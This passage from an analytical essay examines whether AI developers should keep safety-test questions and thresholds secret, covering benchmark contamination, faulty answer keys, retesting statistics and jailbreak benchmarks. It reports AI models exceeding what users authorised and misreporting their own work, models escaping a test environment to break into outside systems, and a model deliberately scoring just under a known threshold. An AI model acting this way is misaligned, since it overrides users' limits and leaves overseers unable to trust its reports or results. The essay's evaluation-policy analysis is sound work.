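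Scale AI has such a stake because it sells training data to AI developers and also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on unpublished questions written by experts. It explains its general approach and excludes models that may have encountered the prompts, but it discloses few details of the tests. Scale may sell a customer training tasks that resemble the ones it later uses to test that customer's model, and outsiders cannot compare the two.

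A developer that tests its own model for a safety policy has an even stronger conflict of interest, because it writes the test, trains the model and stands to lose from a bad result. Keeping the questions secret, as NIST does, will not by itself earn the developer the trust that NIST has. Publishing the test's design would at least let outsiders object if it measures the wrong thing, as critics of xAI objected to MASK. But it would not prove that the hidden questions match the published design. For that, someone independent would have to see the questions or run the test under seal.

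MLCommons, an industry consortium, already runs a safety benchmark along these lines. According to *AILuminate* (2025), it has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential prompts for official grading, both built to the same specification. Anyone can read a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve to replace some of the official ones and to look for signs that a model has been fitted to the test. This design suits refusal tests, which need many similar questions.

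Supporters of full openness reply that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and gives an advantage to people with inside access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) share the concern about inside control, because only the operator of a private benchmark decides who may use it and how to score it. They suggest replacing a fixed share of the questions in every round and releasing the old ones for research, but never using them for scoring again. For a safety policy, this would let outsiders judge the quality of past tests without weakening the next one, if the old questions are safe to publish.

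### Faulty questions that outsiders cannot find

Problems other than contamination also distort scores, and secrecy makes some of them, such as errors in the questions, harder to detect. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 that it removed. Epoch had introduced the benchmark in November 2024 and has published only twelve of its problems, so most mathematicians could not spot the mistakes. Scores rose across the board after the update, while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

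In a dangerous-capability test, an error of this kind is worse than contamination because it can hide a dangerous model. Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks, but the answer key is wrong for one task in five, spread evenly across the test. The model's correct answers to those tasks are marked wrong, so it scores 56%. If the threshold is 60%, the developer concludes that it doesn't need to act.

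Public tests contain serious faults too. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the scoring program required a function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's public tasks were broken. Some of these faults would raise scores, because a test that checks too little will accept an incomplete fix.

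Publishing test questions allows people outside the organisation that wrote them to look for faults, though it does not guarantee that anyone will. When a developer keeps its own test private, that work falls to its staff, who have little incentive to look for mistakes that keep a dangerous-capability score low. OpenAI notes that current models make such audits much cheaper, so staff do have the means to carry them out. A developer that keeps its questions private could reasonably commit to regular audits and publish the share of questions it found faulty, without revealing any of them.

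### Questions that leak during testing

Testing a model can expose a private question even if nobody publishes it. To test a model through its developer's API, the interface that other programs use to send it requests, the tester must send the full question to the developer's servers. The developer may store it, and it may end up in later training data. Truong and colleagues therefore argue that AI tests need stricter secrecy than exams for people, who forget most of what they read.

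Magic's plan to run its private benchmarks on competitors' models carried this risk. Running them through the competitors' APIs would have sent those companies the questions. A test is harder to keep private under a relative threshold than under a fixed one, which requires the developer to test only its own model.

Information can also leak through feedback. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have asked Cognition to run its private coding benchmark, Junior Dev, on their models before release. Cognition gives them scores and describes specific weaknesses, such as difficulty with questions that involve a lot of text. This feedback is useful for improving a model, but a developer that acts on it and then returns for another test begins to tune its model to the benchmark without seeing any questions.

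Testers can slow the leakage by rotating questions, generating new ones and limiting how often a developer may take the test. These measures cost money, so a private test needs a maintenance budget for as long as a policy relies on it.

### FrontierMath and its funding by OpenAI

FrontierMath was private, but OpenAI could see most of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

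Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission before the o3 announcement in December. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the funding came to light only when OpenAI announced its record score. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more transparent and promised to disclose funding and data access from the start in future.

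The two organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter called it an obvious conflict of interest. Someone there also argued that a written promise would expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that it had broken the terms.

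None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the amount of computing used is a simpler explanation for the difference between o3's two scores. But outsiders had no good way to rule out such training. Epoch was still finalising the 50 held-back problems when it published its clarification, so nobody could have used them to check the record score OpenAI had already announced.

Epoch has since made that comparison. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the main set of problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had held back. On the hardest problems the pattern was reversed, and the model solved 25% of those OpenAI could see and 55% of those OpenAI could not. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

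The comparison shows no clear sign of contamination, but it was too small to detect a moderate amount. Epoch had held back the solutions to only 53 problems in the main set, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 15 percentage points in either direction. An error of 10 points could put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold, so a developer that wants a convincing held-back set needs a much larger one.

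Which part of a test needs to stay private depends on what it measures. Withholding the solutions to a mathematics test offers some protection even if the developer has the questions, but withholding the answers to a refusal test offers none, because the developer can train a model to refuse the questions without knowing the answers. A developer that pays an outside organisation to write a refusal test should therefore agree in writing that its training staff will not receive the official questions. The agreement should also allow the organisation to disclose who funded the work.

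## Deciding whether to keep the threshold private

A developer that keeps its test questions private can still publish the score at which it will act. If the questions were public, a model could memorise the answers during training, but publishing a threshold of 60% would not help it answer any of them. The developer therefore needs a separate reason to withhold the threshold.

### What the leading policies publish as numbers

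OpenAI does not publish some of its thresholds. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI describes automated tests that models take before release. It says it has "pre-determined" the levels of performance that would suggest a model has reached a new level of danger, but its account of the process gives neither those levels nor the names of the tests.

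OpenAI does publish other kinds of numbers. Its definition of severe harm, for example, includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It describes its capability levels in words, though some of the wording is fairly specific. The middle level for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful" help to a novice, compared with what the novice could have done with tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a competitor's new model cannot raise it, whereas one could raise Magic's private threshold.

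A published threshold can also be vague and hard to apply, even when it includes a number. In the version of its Preparedness Framework that OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, one sign of the most dangerous level of AI self-improvement was progress at five times the earlier pace for several months. OpenAI measured progress in "generations" of models but didn't define a generation.

Anthropic's numbers concern the cost and pace of automated AI research. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged Google DeepMind's thresholds to be entirely qualitative. None of these three developers has published a test score that triggers a stated response, as Meta has with its 75% on hacking challenges.

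OpenAI uses its undisclosed levels as a screen. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability. Because a high score does not prove that the model has the capability, OpenAI also considers evidence such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". This is a sensible way to use imperfect tests, but as with Magic's private benchmarks, outsiders cannot tell whether a level is too high to catch a dangerous model.

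### Reasons for withholding the number, and replies to them

People often defend secrecy by arguing that if a threshold is known, everyone will aim to stop just below it. People do game published scoring rules. U.S. News published the weights in its ranking of American law schools, and some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students, which raised the median test score of their full-time class. Others created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

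The law schools could do this because U.S. News told them the weights. A developer that sets its own threshold already knows it, so keeping the number from the public doesn't stop the developer from aiming below it. Publishing the threshold would make this easier to notice. If a developer's threshold is 50% and its last four models scored 48%, 49%, 47% and 49%, anyone who can see all five numbers has reason to ask whether the developer aimed below the threshold.

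The argument for keeping the threshold private is stronger when someone other than the developer chooses it. A government agency might reasonably keep its threshold from the companies it tests. Inside a company, managers might keep it from the team that trains the model. Publishing the threshold also creates a small risk that a model will learn it from its training data and deliberately score just below it. But a model that can do this could also hide its abilities without knowing the threshold, by failing more of the questions. Better elicitation would help whether or not the model knows the threshold.

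Developers also say that their tests are too immature for fixed numbers. The tests do become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. A policy that relied on an ExploitBench score would then have needed revision. The whole policy can become outdated too. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

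A developer can publish a threshold and still revise it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, shows one way to do this. For each benchmark, public or private, the developer publishes an "early warning" score below which it is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. It also publishes the scores it would expect from a model that has it. If a private benchmark is still being built, the developer can use human experts' performance as a provisional threshold. A committee approves any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer publicly records and justifies the change.

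The template leaves the numbers blank, and METR warns that its provisions for dangerous models may not be adequate for the most advanced developers. It still addresses the objection about revision, because the developer can change its mind but has to do so in public. This matters most when a model is close to the threshold, since the developer then has the strongest motive to find fault with the test.

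Publishing a threshold might also reveal commercial plans. If a company sets a threshold slightly above its current model's score and schedules new security measures for the autumn, rivals can guess when it expects its next big improvement. However, the company can withhold the schedule and the forecast, which reveal more than the threshold does. It can also base the threshold on public information. METR's template lists the scores of an average human expert (38.4%) and OpenAI's o1 model (33%) beside the blank for one biology benchmark. A competitor would learn almost nothing about the company's next product from a threshold well below both.

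A better objection to publishing the threshold is that readers may treat any model below it as safe. Simple benchmarks are poor measures of real danger, and a developer should be able to act on other evidence. It can still do so if it publishes the threshold as a minimum condition, as xAI could have done with its old limits.

### What outsiders lose when the number is secret

Suppose two developers each test a model and get a score of 58%. The first developer's threshold was already 60%. The second developer's threshold was 55%, but the company raised it to 60% after seeing the result. Both then announce that their model did not reach the threshold. Both announcements are literally true, but only the first developer kept its commitment. The public cannot tell the two cases apart unless someone independent holds a dated copy of the original threshold.

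The second developer may have acted in good faith. People look harder for faults in a test when they dislike its result, and an immature test usually has some. The developer's staff might find several faulty questions, conclude that the old threshold was too strict, and never ask whether they would have looked for faults if the score had been 52%.

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't state how much risk it will accept still sets a limit in practice through the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders can examine a stated limit much more easily than an implied one. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25% for defining such limits, so a company that keeps its test scores secret is usually also vague about what those scores are meant to help prevent.

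### How repeated tests can defeat a threshold

A developer can also get below its threshold by testing again, without changing the threshold. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%, and a model's true score, the average it would get over endless testing, is 52%. Each test has a standard error of 5 points, which is about right for 100 questions.

The true score is 0.4 standard errors above the threshold, so a single test score falls below it about 34% of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests, all five scores reach the 50% threshold about 12% of the time (0.66 to the fifth power), so the lowest score falls below it about 88% of the time. A developer that reports only its lowest score will usually report that the model does not need the safeguards.

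A team can do this without intending to cheat. If it sees a score of 54%, it may suspect a software fault, repair something and run the test again. If the next score is 48%, it has no similar reason to doubt the result and stops. A team willing to repeat the test up to four times in this way has the same 88% chance of ending below the threshold.

It would help if the developer decided in advance how many tests to run and used the average score. It could also add a safety margin by requiring safeguards at 45%, although it considers 50% the dangerous level. The table shows how often each rule would miss the model whose true score is 52%, and how often it would require safeguards for a weaker model at 45%.

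| Rule | Model at 52% avoids safeguards | Model at 45% must add safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One test, act at 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Lowest of five tests, act at 50% | 88% | Less than 0.1% |
| Average of five tests, act at 50% | 19% | 1% |
| One test, act at 45% | 8% | 50% |
| Lowest of five tests, act at 45% | 34% | 3% |
| Average of five tests, act at 45% | 0.1% | 50% |

A margin of 5 points works well if the developer tests once, but if it tests five times and uses the lowest result, the chance of missing the model rises back to 34%, the same as for a single test with no margin. Averaging the five results reduces that chance even without a margin, and combining the average with the margin almost eliminates it. However, the margin means that half of the models at 45% would get safeguards they may not need. A developer could reasonably choose a smaller margin to reduce that share, but it should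 choose before it sees any scores.

The calculation assumes that each test uses new questions. Five runs on the same questions would share many of their errors, so the lowest result would be less misleading and the average less accurate. Averaging also cannot correct for poor elicitation, which lowers every result. OpenAI accounts for this by treating the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more from it.

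OpenAI also applies "appropriate safety margins", and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. This is cautious, but OpenAI does not publish the size of the margins, so it could reduce them without anyone outside noticing. To make a threshold checkable, a developer would have to publish the threshold, the margin, the number of tests and how it combines the results.

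### Two economic models of hidden and random rules

Economists and computer scientists have studied when uncertainty about a rule discourages gaming. Truong and colleagues base their recommendation to hide scoring thresholds partly on two of these studies. Both are useful, but neither supports a developer keeping its own threshold secret.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analysed an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. Only the worker knows which task they find easier. If the employer publishes how much each task counts towards pay, the worker concentrates on whichever pays more for their effort. The researchers proved that no choice of published linear pay formulas could get both workers who find the first task easier and workers who find the second easier to put effort into both tasks.

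The employer can do better by writing two formulas, each favouring a different task, and promising to pick one at random after the work is done. Suppose a hospital has 100 units of effort to divide between shortening waiting times and reducing infections. If an inspector announces that waiting times count for 80% and infections for 20%, the hospital puts everything into waiting times and scores 80. If the inspector will instead toss a coin afterwards to decide which goal gets the 80%, that strategy scores either 80 or 20, while an even split scores 50 either way. A hospital that dislikes risk will choose the even split, which is what patients need.

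Uncertainty raises the employer's costs, because workers who dislike risk expect higher pay for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues found that published weights work better if the worker doesn't privately know which task is easier, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer has little need for a balance between the tasks. It is unclear how strongly an AI developer dislikes this kind of risk, so the result may not apply well even to tests run by a government.

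The hospital in this example knows both formulas and the odds, and lacks only the result of the coin toss. An agency could do the same by telling developers that it will examine either their biological safeguards or their cyber safeguards in depth, then drawing lots once the safeguards are finished. Developers would then have a reason to build both. This argument supports keeping developers uncertain about which tests will count, but it has little bearing on whether to hide the pass mark of a single test.

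In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) studied a single decision based on a single score. Suppose half of a university's applicants are qualified and have high test scores, and the other half are unqualified and have low ones. An unqualified applicant can get a high score through test preparation, which costs half of what a place is worth to them. If the university admits everyone with a high score, all the unqualified applicants prepare and get in, so the university is right about only half of the applicants.

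Suppose the university announces that it will admit every applicant with a high score and a random half of those with a low score. Preparing would raise an unqualified applicant's chance of admission from 50% to 100%. That gain is exactly balanced by the effort required, so the applicant has no reason to prepare. The university is then right about all of the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, or 75% overall. Braverman and Garg proved that, under fairly simple assumptions about the effort needed to change a score, one of the most efficient random rules always leaves applicants with no reason to change theirs. They defined an efficient rule as one that is accurate and doesn't make qualified people waste effort.

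However, the university has to keep its promise. Once nobody is preparing, it could make better decisions by rejecting everyone with a low score. Applicants who expect this will start preparing again. The benefit therefore depends on a public rule that the university cannot abandon. Braverman and Garg considered secrecy as an alternative and called it impractical, because information leaks over time and people increasingly demand transparency.

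Their model also gives each applicant only one attempt. A low-scoring applicant who could apply five times would have about a 97% chance of being admitted. Randomness discourages gaming only if those being judged cannot keep trying, and a developer that runs its own tests can usually repeat them.

A lottery that exempted some dangerous models from safeguards would be hard to defend. Random selection would be more useful below the threshold, where an outside body could choose some models for a second, independent test. A developer that had lowered a model's score from 52% to 48% would then risk discovery.

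### When the developer sets its own threshold

In both studies, one party sets the rule and another is scored. Truong and colleagues keep this division when they apply the studies to AI, treating the body that creates the benchmark, perhaps working with a government, as the employer and the developer as the worker. Under a safety policy, however, the developer fills both roles. It knows the secret formula, and if the policy uses a coin toss, the developer tosses the coin and can repeat the toss.

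Keeping the threshold from the training team restores some of the separation. But the staff who know it report to executives who lose revenue if a model is delayed and who can ask them to reconsider. An outside body that sets the threshold, or that must approve any change to it, comes closer to the situation in the two studies.

The main part of the theory that remains is the importance of commitment. In Braverman and Garg's model, the university gains from a rule only if applicants believe it will follow the rule even when it would prefer not to. Publishing a threshold is one of the easiest ways for a developer to commit itself.

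### Bank stress tests

The US Federal Reserve's stress tests are a long-running example of partial secrecy in which the rule-setter is separate from the party being scored. Each year the Fed estimates how much the largest banks would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. Since 2020, the result has helped determine how much capital (shareholders' money available to absorb losses) each bank must hold.

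The Fed published the recession scenario, the minimum capital ratios and each bank's results, but it kept the models that estimate losses under the scenario partly confidential. It gave its reasons in a 2019 policy statement on stress testing. If banks knew the models in full, they could rearrange their holdings to improve their results without becoming safer. They might also all buy the assets that did well in the models, which would make them vulnerable to the same shock, or copy the Fed's models instead of learning to measure their own risks.

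Banks objected that they could not work out why their results changed from year to year, which made it hard to plan. They also argued that the models in effect set a legal requirement, so the public should have had a chance to comment on them. In December 2024 several trade groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio.

In October 2025 the Fed published detailed documentation of its stress-test models for comment. It also proposed to invite comments on its scenarios every year, and on important changes to the models before using them. Michael Barr, a Fed board member who formerly led its bank supervision, opposed the plan. In February 2026 the board settled that year's scenarios but left banks' existing stress-related capital requirements in place until 2027, so that it could consider comments on the models first.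 It will therefore take time to learn whether banks exploit the published details.

This precedent supports keeping part of a test confidential from the party being tested, but it doesn't support a secret threshold, because the capital minimums were public throughout. It also shows how the tested party can push back. The banks had money, lawyers and a direct interest in finding out how the Fed judged them. When a developer keeps its own threshold secret, the developer is the tested party, so it already knows the rule and has no reason to object. The rule is hidden from the public, who have much less power than the banks had to force disclosure.

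### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A private standard can still stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them accurately what work it had done.

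Outsiders learned what the tests were about and what OpenAI decided, but little about how the results led to the decision. Jain told The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal's report did not identify the evaluations. The public accounts gave no scores and no pass mark. Jain called the company's standard for safety and alignment "extremely high", but readers can't use that description to compare it with another company's standard or with OpenAI's own a year earlier.

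A reader also could not have predicted the decision from OpenAI's published capability levels. The levels for loss of control describe what a model can do, such as evade monitoring, and do not limit how often it may exceed its instructions. OpenAI does promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but almost any decision would be consistent with that promise. The company has also described a "blocking" alignment evaluation that comes before it uses models such as GPT-6 Astra internally, but that description doesn't give a pass mark either.

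OpenAI had been more open about the earlier Astra model four weeks before. Its published threshold for critical cyber capability covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met this threshold and described how the model had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Readers could compare this evidence with the published wording and see why OpenAI reached its conclusion, even though the threshold contained no score.

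The safeguards were harder to judge because OpenAI did not say what refusal rate it required. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have passed comfortably or narrowly, or OpenAI may have had no fixed threshold and decided that the improvement was large enough.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its internal standards have some force, because the company gave up a planned release just before its annual developer conference. Safety may not have been the only reason. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The evidence is also one-sided, because the public hears about a private standard when it stops a release,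 but would probably have heard nothing if OpenAI had lowered the standard slightly and released the model. If a later model passes, people will have reason to ask whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the standard.

Jain described a trade-off that may help explain why OpenAI gave no single number. A model that is very careful not to exceed its authority may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. A developer weighing these qualities against each other may not have one pass mark to publish. It could still describe a test and set a public limit on how often a model may exceed its authority in it. It could also adopt a simpler rule, that no new model may do worse on that test than the one it replaces, and publish both results at each release. The developer could follow either rule without revealing the test questions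 or its commercial plans.

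## Withholding details that could help an attacker

A developer may also withhold part of a trigger because publishing it could help someone carry out an attack. This is the most serious argument for secrecy, since an attack would harm the public and the developer could not take the information back. But the argument applies strongly to some parts of a trigger and barely to others.

### Why test materials can be dangerous

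An effective test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or conduct a cyberattack may need detailed questions and answers about doing so, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's federal innovation department.

A finished test may help an attacker more than the scattered facts behind it. If experts write questions about the steps where amateurs usually fail, the questions show which steps are hard. The scoring key sets out what a correct answer contains, and a model's best answers may amount to instructions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's biological test, which covers five stages of creating a threat, from the initial idea to release. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed scoring guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. Publishing the scoring guides could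 reveal a great deal to an attacker, whereas the names of the stages reveal little.

Jailbreak prompts are dangerous because attackers can reuse them. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards during a test may also work on other models. A developer can often block the prompt in a model it runs on its own servers, but not in copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

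Publishing some tests would do little to help attackers. Meta's simple hacking challenges may come from past competitions, which attackers can already study. Magic's private benchmarks measured ordinary software engineering, so the risk of helping attackers could hardly have justified keeping them secret.

### Questions, answers and threat scenarios

The case for secrecy is strongest for test content, but a developer can still show readers what the content is like. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, under which developers should publish at least one question with a sample answer and may black out the dangerous parts. The paper's example shows that the question requires a detailed laboratory plan and is about average in difficulty, but hides the organism and the plan itself.

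The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, gave similar advice in March 2025. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined reports that three Forum members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published between April and June 2025. None contained an example question. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether it required a model to recall facts or to plan. Publishing one redacted question would have helped readers tell which, while keeping the other 32 secret.

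Developers can also publish most of the test design and release records of the results without the dangerous text. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, labels each record with its subject, the kind of prompt, and whether the model answered, refused or was blocked by its provider. Other researchers can use these labels to reproduce the overall results.

Threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use a model to cause a particular harm, are harder to classify. Readers need at least an outline of the scenario to judge whether a test measures the right thing, but a complete scenario starts to resemble a plan for causing the harm. The Frontier Model Forum would share fully specified scenarios only with trusted experts and agencies, and would keep those for the gravest threats mostly private.

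Meta publishes its scenarios in outline. In one, small groups with low or moderate skills succeed at complex chemical or biological work. Meta gives examples of the abilities a model would need to help them, such as PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, but withholds the full list of steps and abilities. This is reasonable, although the case for it is weaker than the case for withholding test answers, because an attacker could learn from the list what to do but not how to do it. Without the list, readers cannot tell whether Meta's tests cover every important step or miss the one where a model would help most.

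In February 2025, Meta wrote that it wanted to better understand how to balance transparency and security (Meta, 2025), and the April 2026 version of its explanation has nearly the same sentence. After fourteen months, the company could at least have said what it had learned, such as which kinds of steps it now considers safe to name.

### The risk category, the threshold and the response

An attacker can't learn how to make a weapon from a threshold of 60%, or from the risk category, since everyone already knows that developers worry about biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the thresholds of six member companies side by side (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It also describes, in general terms, abilities that would suggest a model had reached a threshold, such as helping someone acquire materials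 or troubleshoot a protocol. The Forum omitted several of Meta's scenarios, but this is not evidence of secrecy, because its table covers only the points on which members largely agree.

The thresholds in that table are verbal, but the STREAM standard is good evidence that numerical thresholds are no more sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including specialists in chemical and biological misuse and staff at AI companies, and changed or removed requirements flagged as potentially sensitive. Under the final standard, developers should still publish the scores that would suggest a dangerous capability is present or absent, and say whether they chose those scores before running the test. xAI's former policy was consistent with this, because it included the 1-in-20 limit for its internal biology and chemistry test but not the questions.

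An attacker could use one kind of number, the settings inside a safeguard. For example, if a company suspends any account that sends five suspicious requests in a day, an attacker who knows the rule will stop at four. The developer can keep such settings secret and still publish the score at which a model must have safeguards. Similarly, a policy can promise filters that block a stated share of harmful requests without explaining how the filters recognise them.

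### Whether a score tells attackers which model to use

A more plausible objection to publishing results is that they direct attackers to the model most useful to them. The Frontier Model Forum warns evaluators not to draw undue attention to models that are both poorly protected and good at producing harmful information.

The concern about helping attackers is weak for scores that measure only capability. If three models score 71%, 74% and 76% on a test of biological knowledge, an attacker gains little by choosing the third. Ordinary benchmarks already show which models are strongest. Developers also often run dangerous-capability tests on versions without safeguards, and the public cannot use those versions unless the model is open-weight.

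A score for safeguards is more useful to an attacker. If one model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and another refuses 60%, the second is the obvious one to try. Attackers could discover a gap that large by testing both models, though they would risk being noticed. Publishing the figures also informs customers and governments, who can press the weaker developer to improve. The case for delay is much stronger when a report would reveal a specific weakness and how to exploit it. The Forum suggests withholding such details until the developer has fixed the problem, or for a set period such as 12 months.

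Some organisations have decided that naming models is worth the risk. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI reported that three competitors' open-weight models, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, seemed able to bring together dangerous biological information for all five stages of its test. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, went further in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by ranking four leading models from least to most secure. These decisions make it hard for a developer to claim that publishing one aggregate score for its own model would be reckless, though they do not prove that rankings are harmless.

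The objection is weakest when a developer announces that its model is below a threshold, because an accurate score then leads attackers to a model that cannot help them much. Outsiders also have the most need to check this claim, since it allows the developer to release the model without extra safeguards. The Forum notes that some experts want greater openness in this situation. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

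### How MLCommons divides its results

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, also runs a benchmark of how well models resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes testing eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. Across all the models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

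MLCommons published an overall grade for each model and how much its safety fell under attack. It published results by type of harm and by type of attack only as averages across the eight models. Readers can see that requests about indiscriminate weapons showed one of the largest increases in unsafe answers, but not which model performed worst on them. MLCommons withheld the rewritten prompts and the code that produced them, and did not identify the specific attacks. The original requests came from its practice set, so the secrecy mainly hides the wording that gets past a model's refusals.

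Maple and colleagues based these decisions on the worst realistic harm from publication, not the typical harm. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the material had a lawful use, and how sophisticated the likely attackers were. They also asked whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical materials. The last question is especially useful because publishing a fact does less damage if the main obstacle is obtaining materials.

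MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages for indiscriminate weapons. It gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny, but expects to release results for individual models in future because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to this abuse.

MLCommons currently withholds each model's results for individual types of harm, mainly because they are not accurate enough, with only 24 original requests for each type. If a model's true rate of unsafe answers were 20%, a sample of 24 independent requests would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the automated grader also makes mistakes. Few readers would have objected if MLCommons had attributed all these omissions to security, so admitting the measurement problem makes its security reasons more believable.

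MLCommons gives only authorised auditors and researchers access to the full evidence. The access it has reported so far includes a review of the attack code by one of its own member organisations. This is better than no review, but a reviewer without ties to the consortium would provide stronger assurance.

### When "security" covers other motives

Evidence that a model is easy to misuse can help an attacker and embarrass the model's developer, so a developer may withhold it partly to protect its reputation while citing only the risk of attack. Researchers who join OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's covers even the problems it has fixed, unless it agrees to disclosure. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave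 (2026) argue that such terms protect companies' reputations more than the public.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, which anyone can join without a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic created it after the US government reportedly suspended access to its Claude Fable 5 model over cyber concerns. They think this suggests that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, determines how open a company is. Companies may instead be more secretive about biological jailbreaks because dangerous biological information remains useful to an attacker after the developer fixes the jailbreak that produced it, whereas software companies can repair the flaws that a cyberattack exploits. But this would justify hiding the model's answers, not the number of successful jailbreaks or how long the developer took to fix them.

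Both writers have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper once reported a serious jailbreak to xAI and received only an automated reply. Their proposal is still modest. Harmful answers and full prompts would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a deadline had passed. They could also warn governments and other affected developers.

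Similar criticism comes from people who clearly take misuse seriously. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, faults developers for measuring safety privately, against standards they set themselves.

Commercial motives can be just as hard to separate from security concerns. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers group hazardous test data with merely proprietary data, so a reader who knows only that a dataset is restricted cannot tell which kind it is. Meta promises to explain its redactions where it can do so without creating undue risk. A company may have a legal right to protect trade secrets, but it should not describe their disclosure as a danger to the public.

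### What a good justification contains

Suppose a developer has a private test of 200 virology questions with a threshold of 60%, and the developer's new model scores 52%. If the developer writes only that it has withheld the test "for security reasons", readers cannot judge whether the secrecy is necessary or how far it extends.

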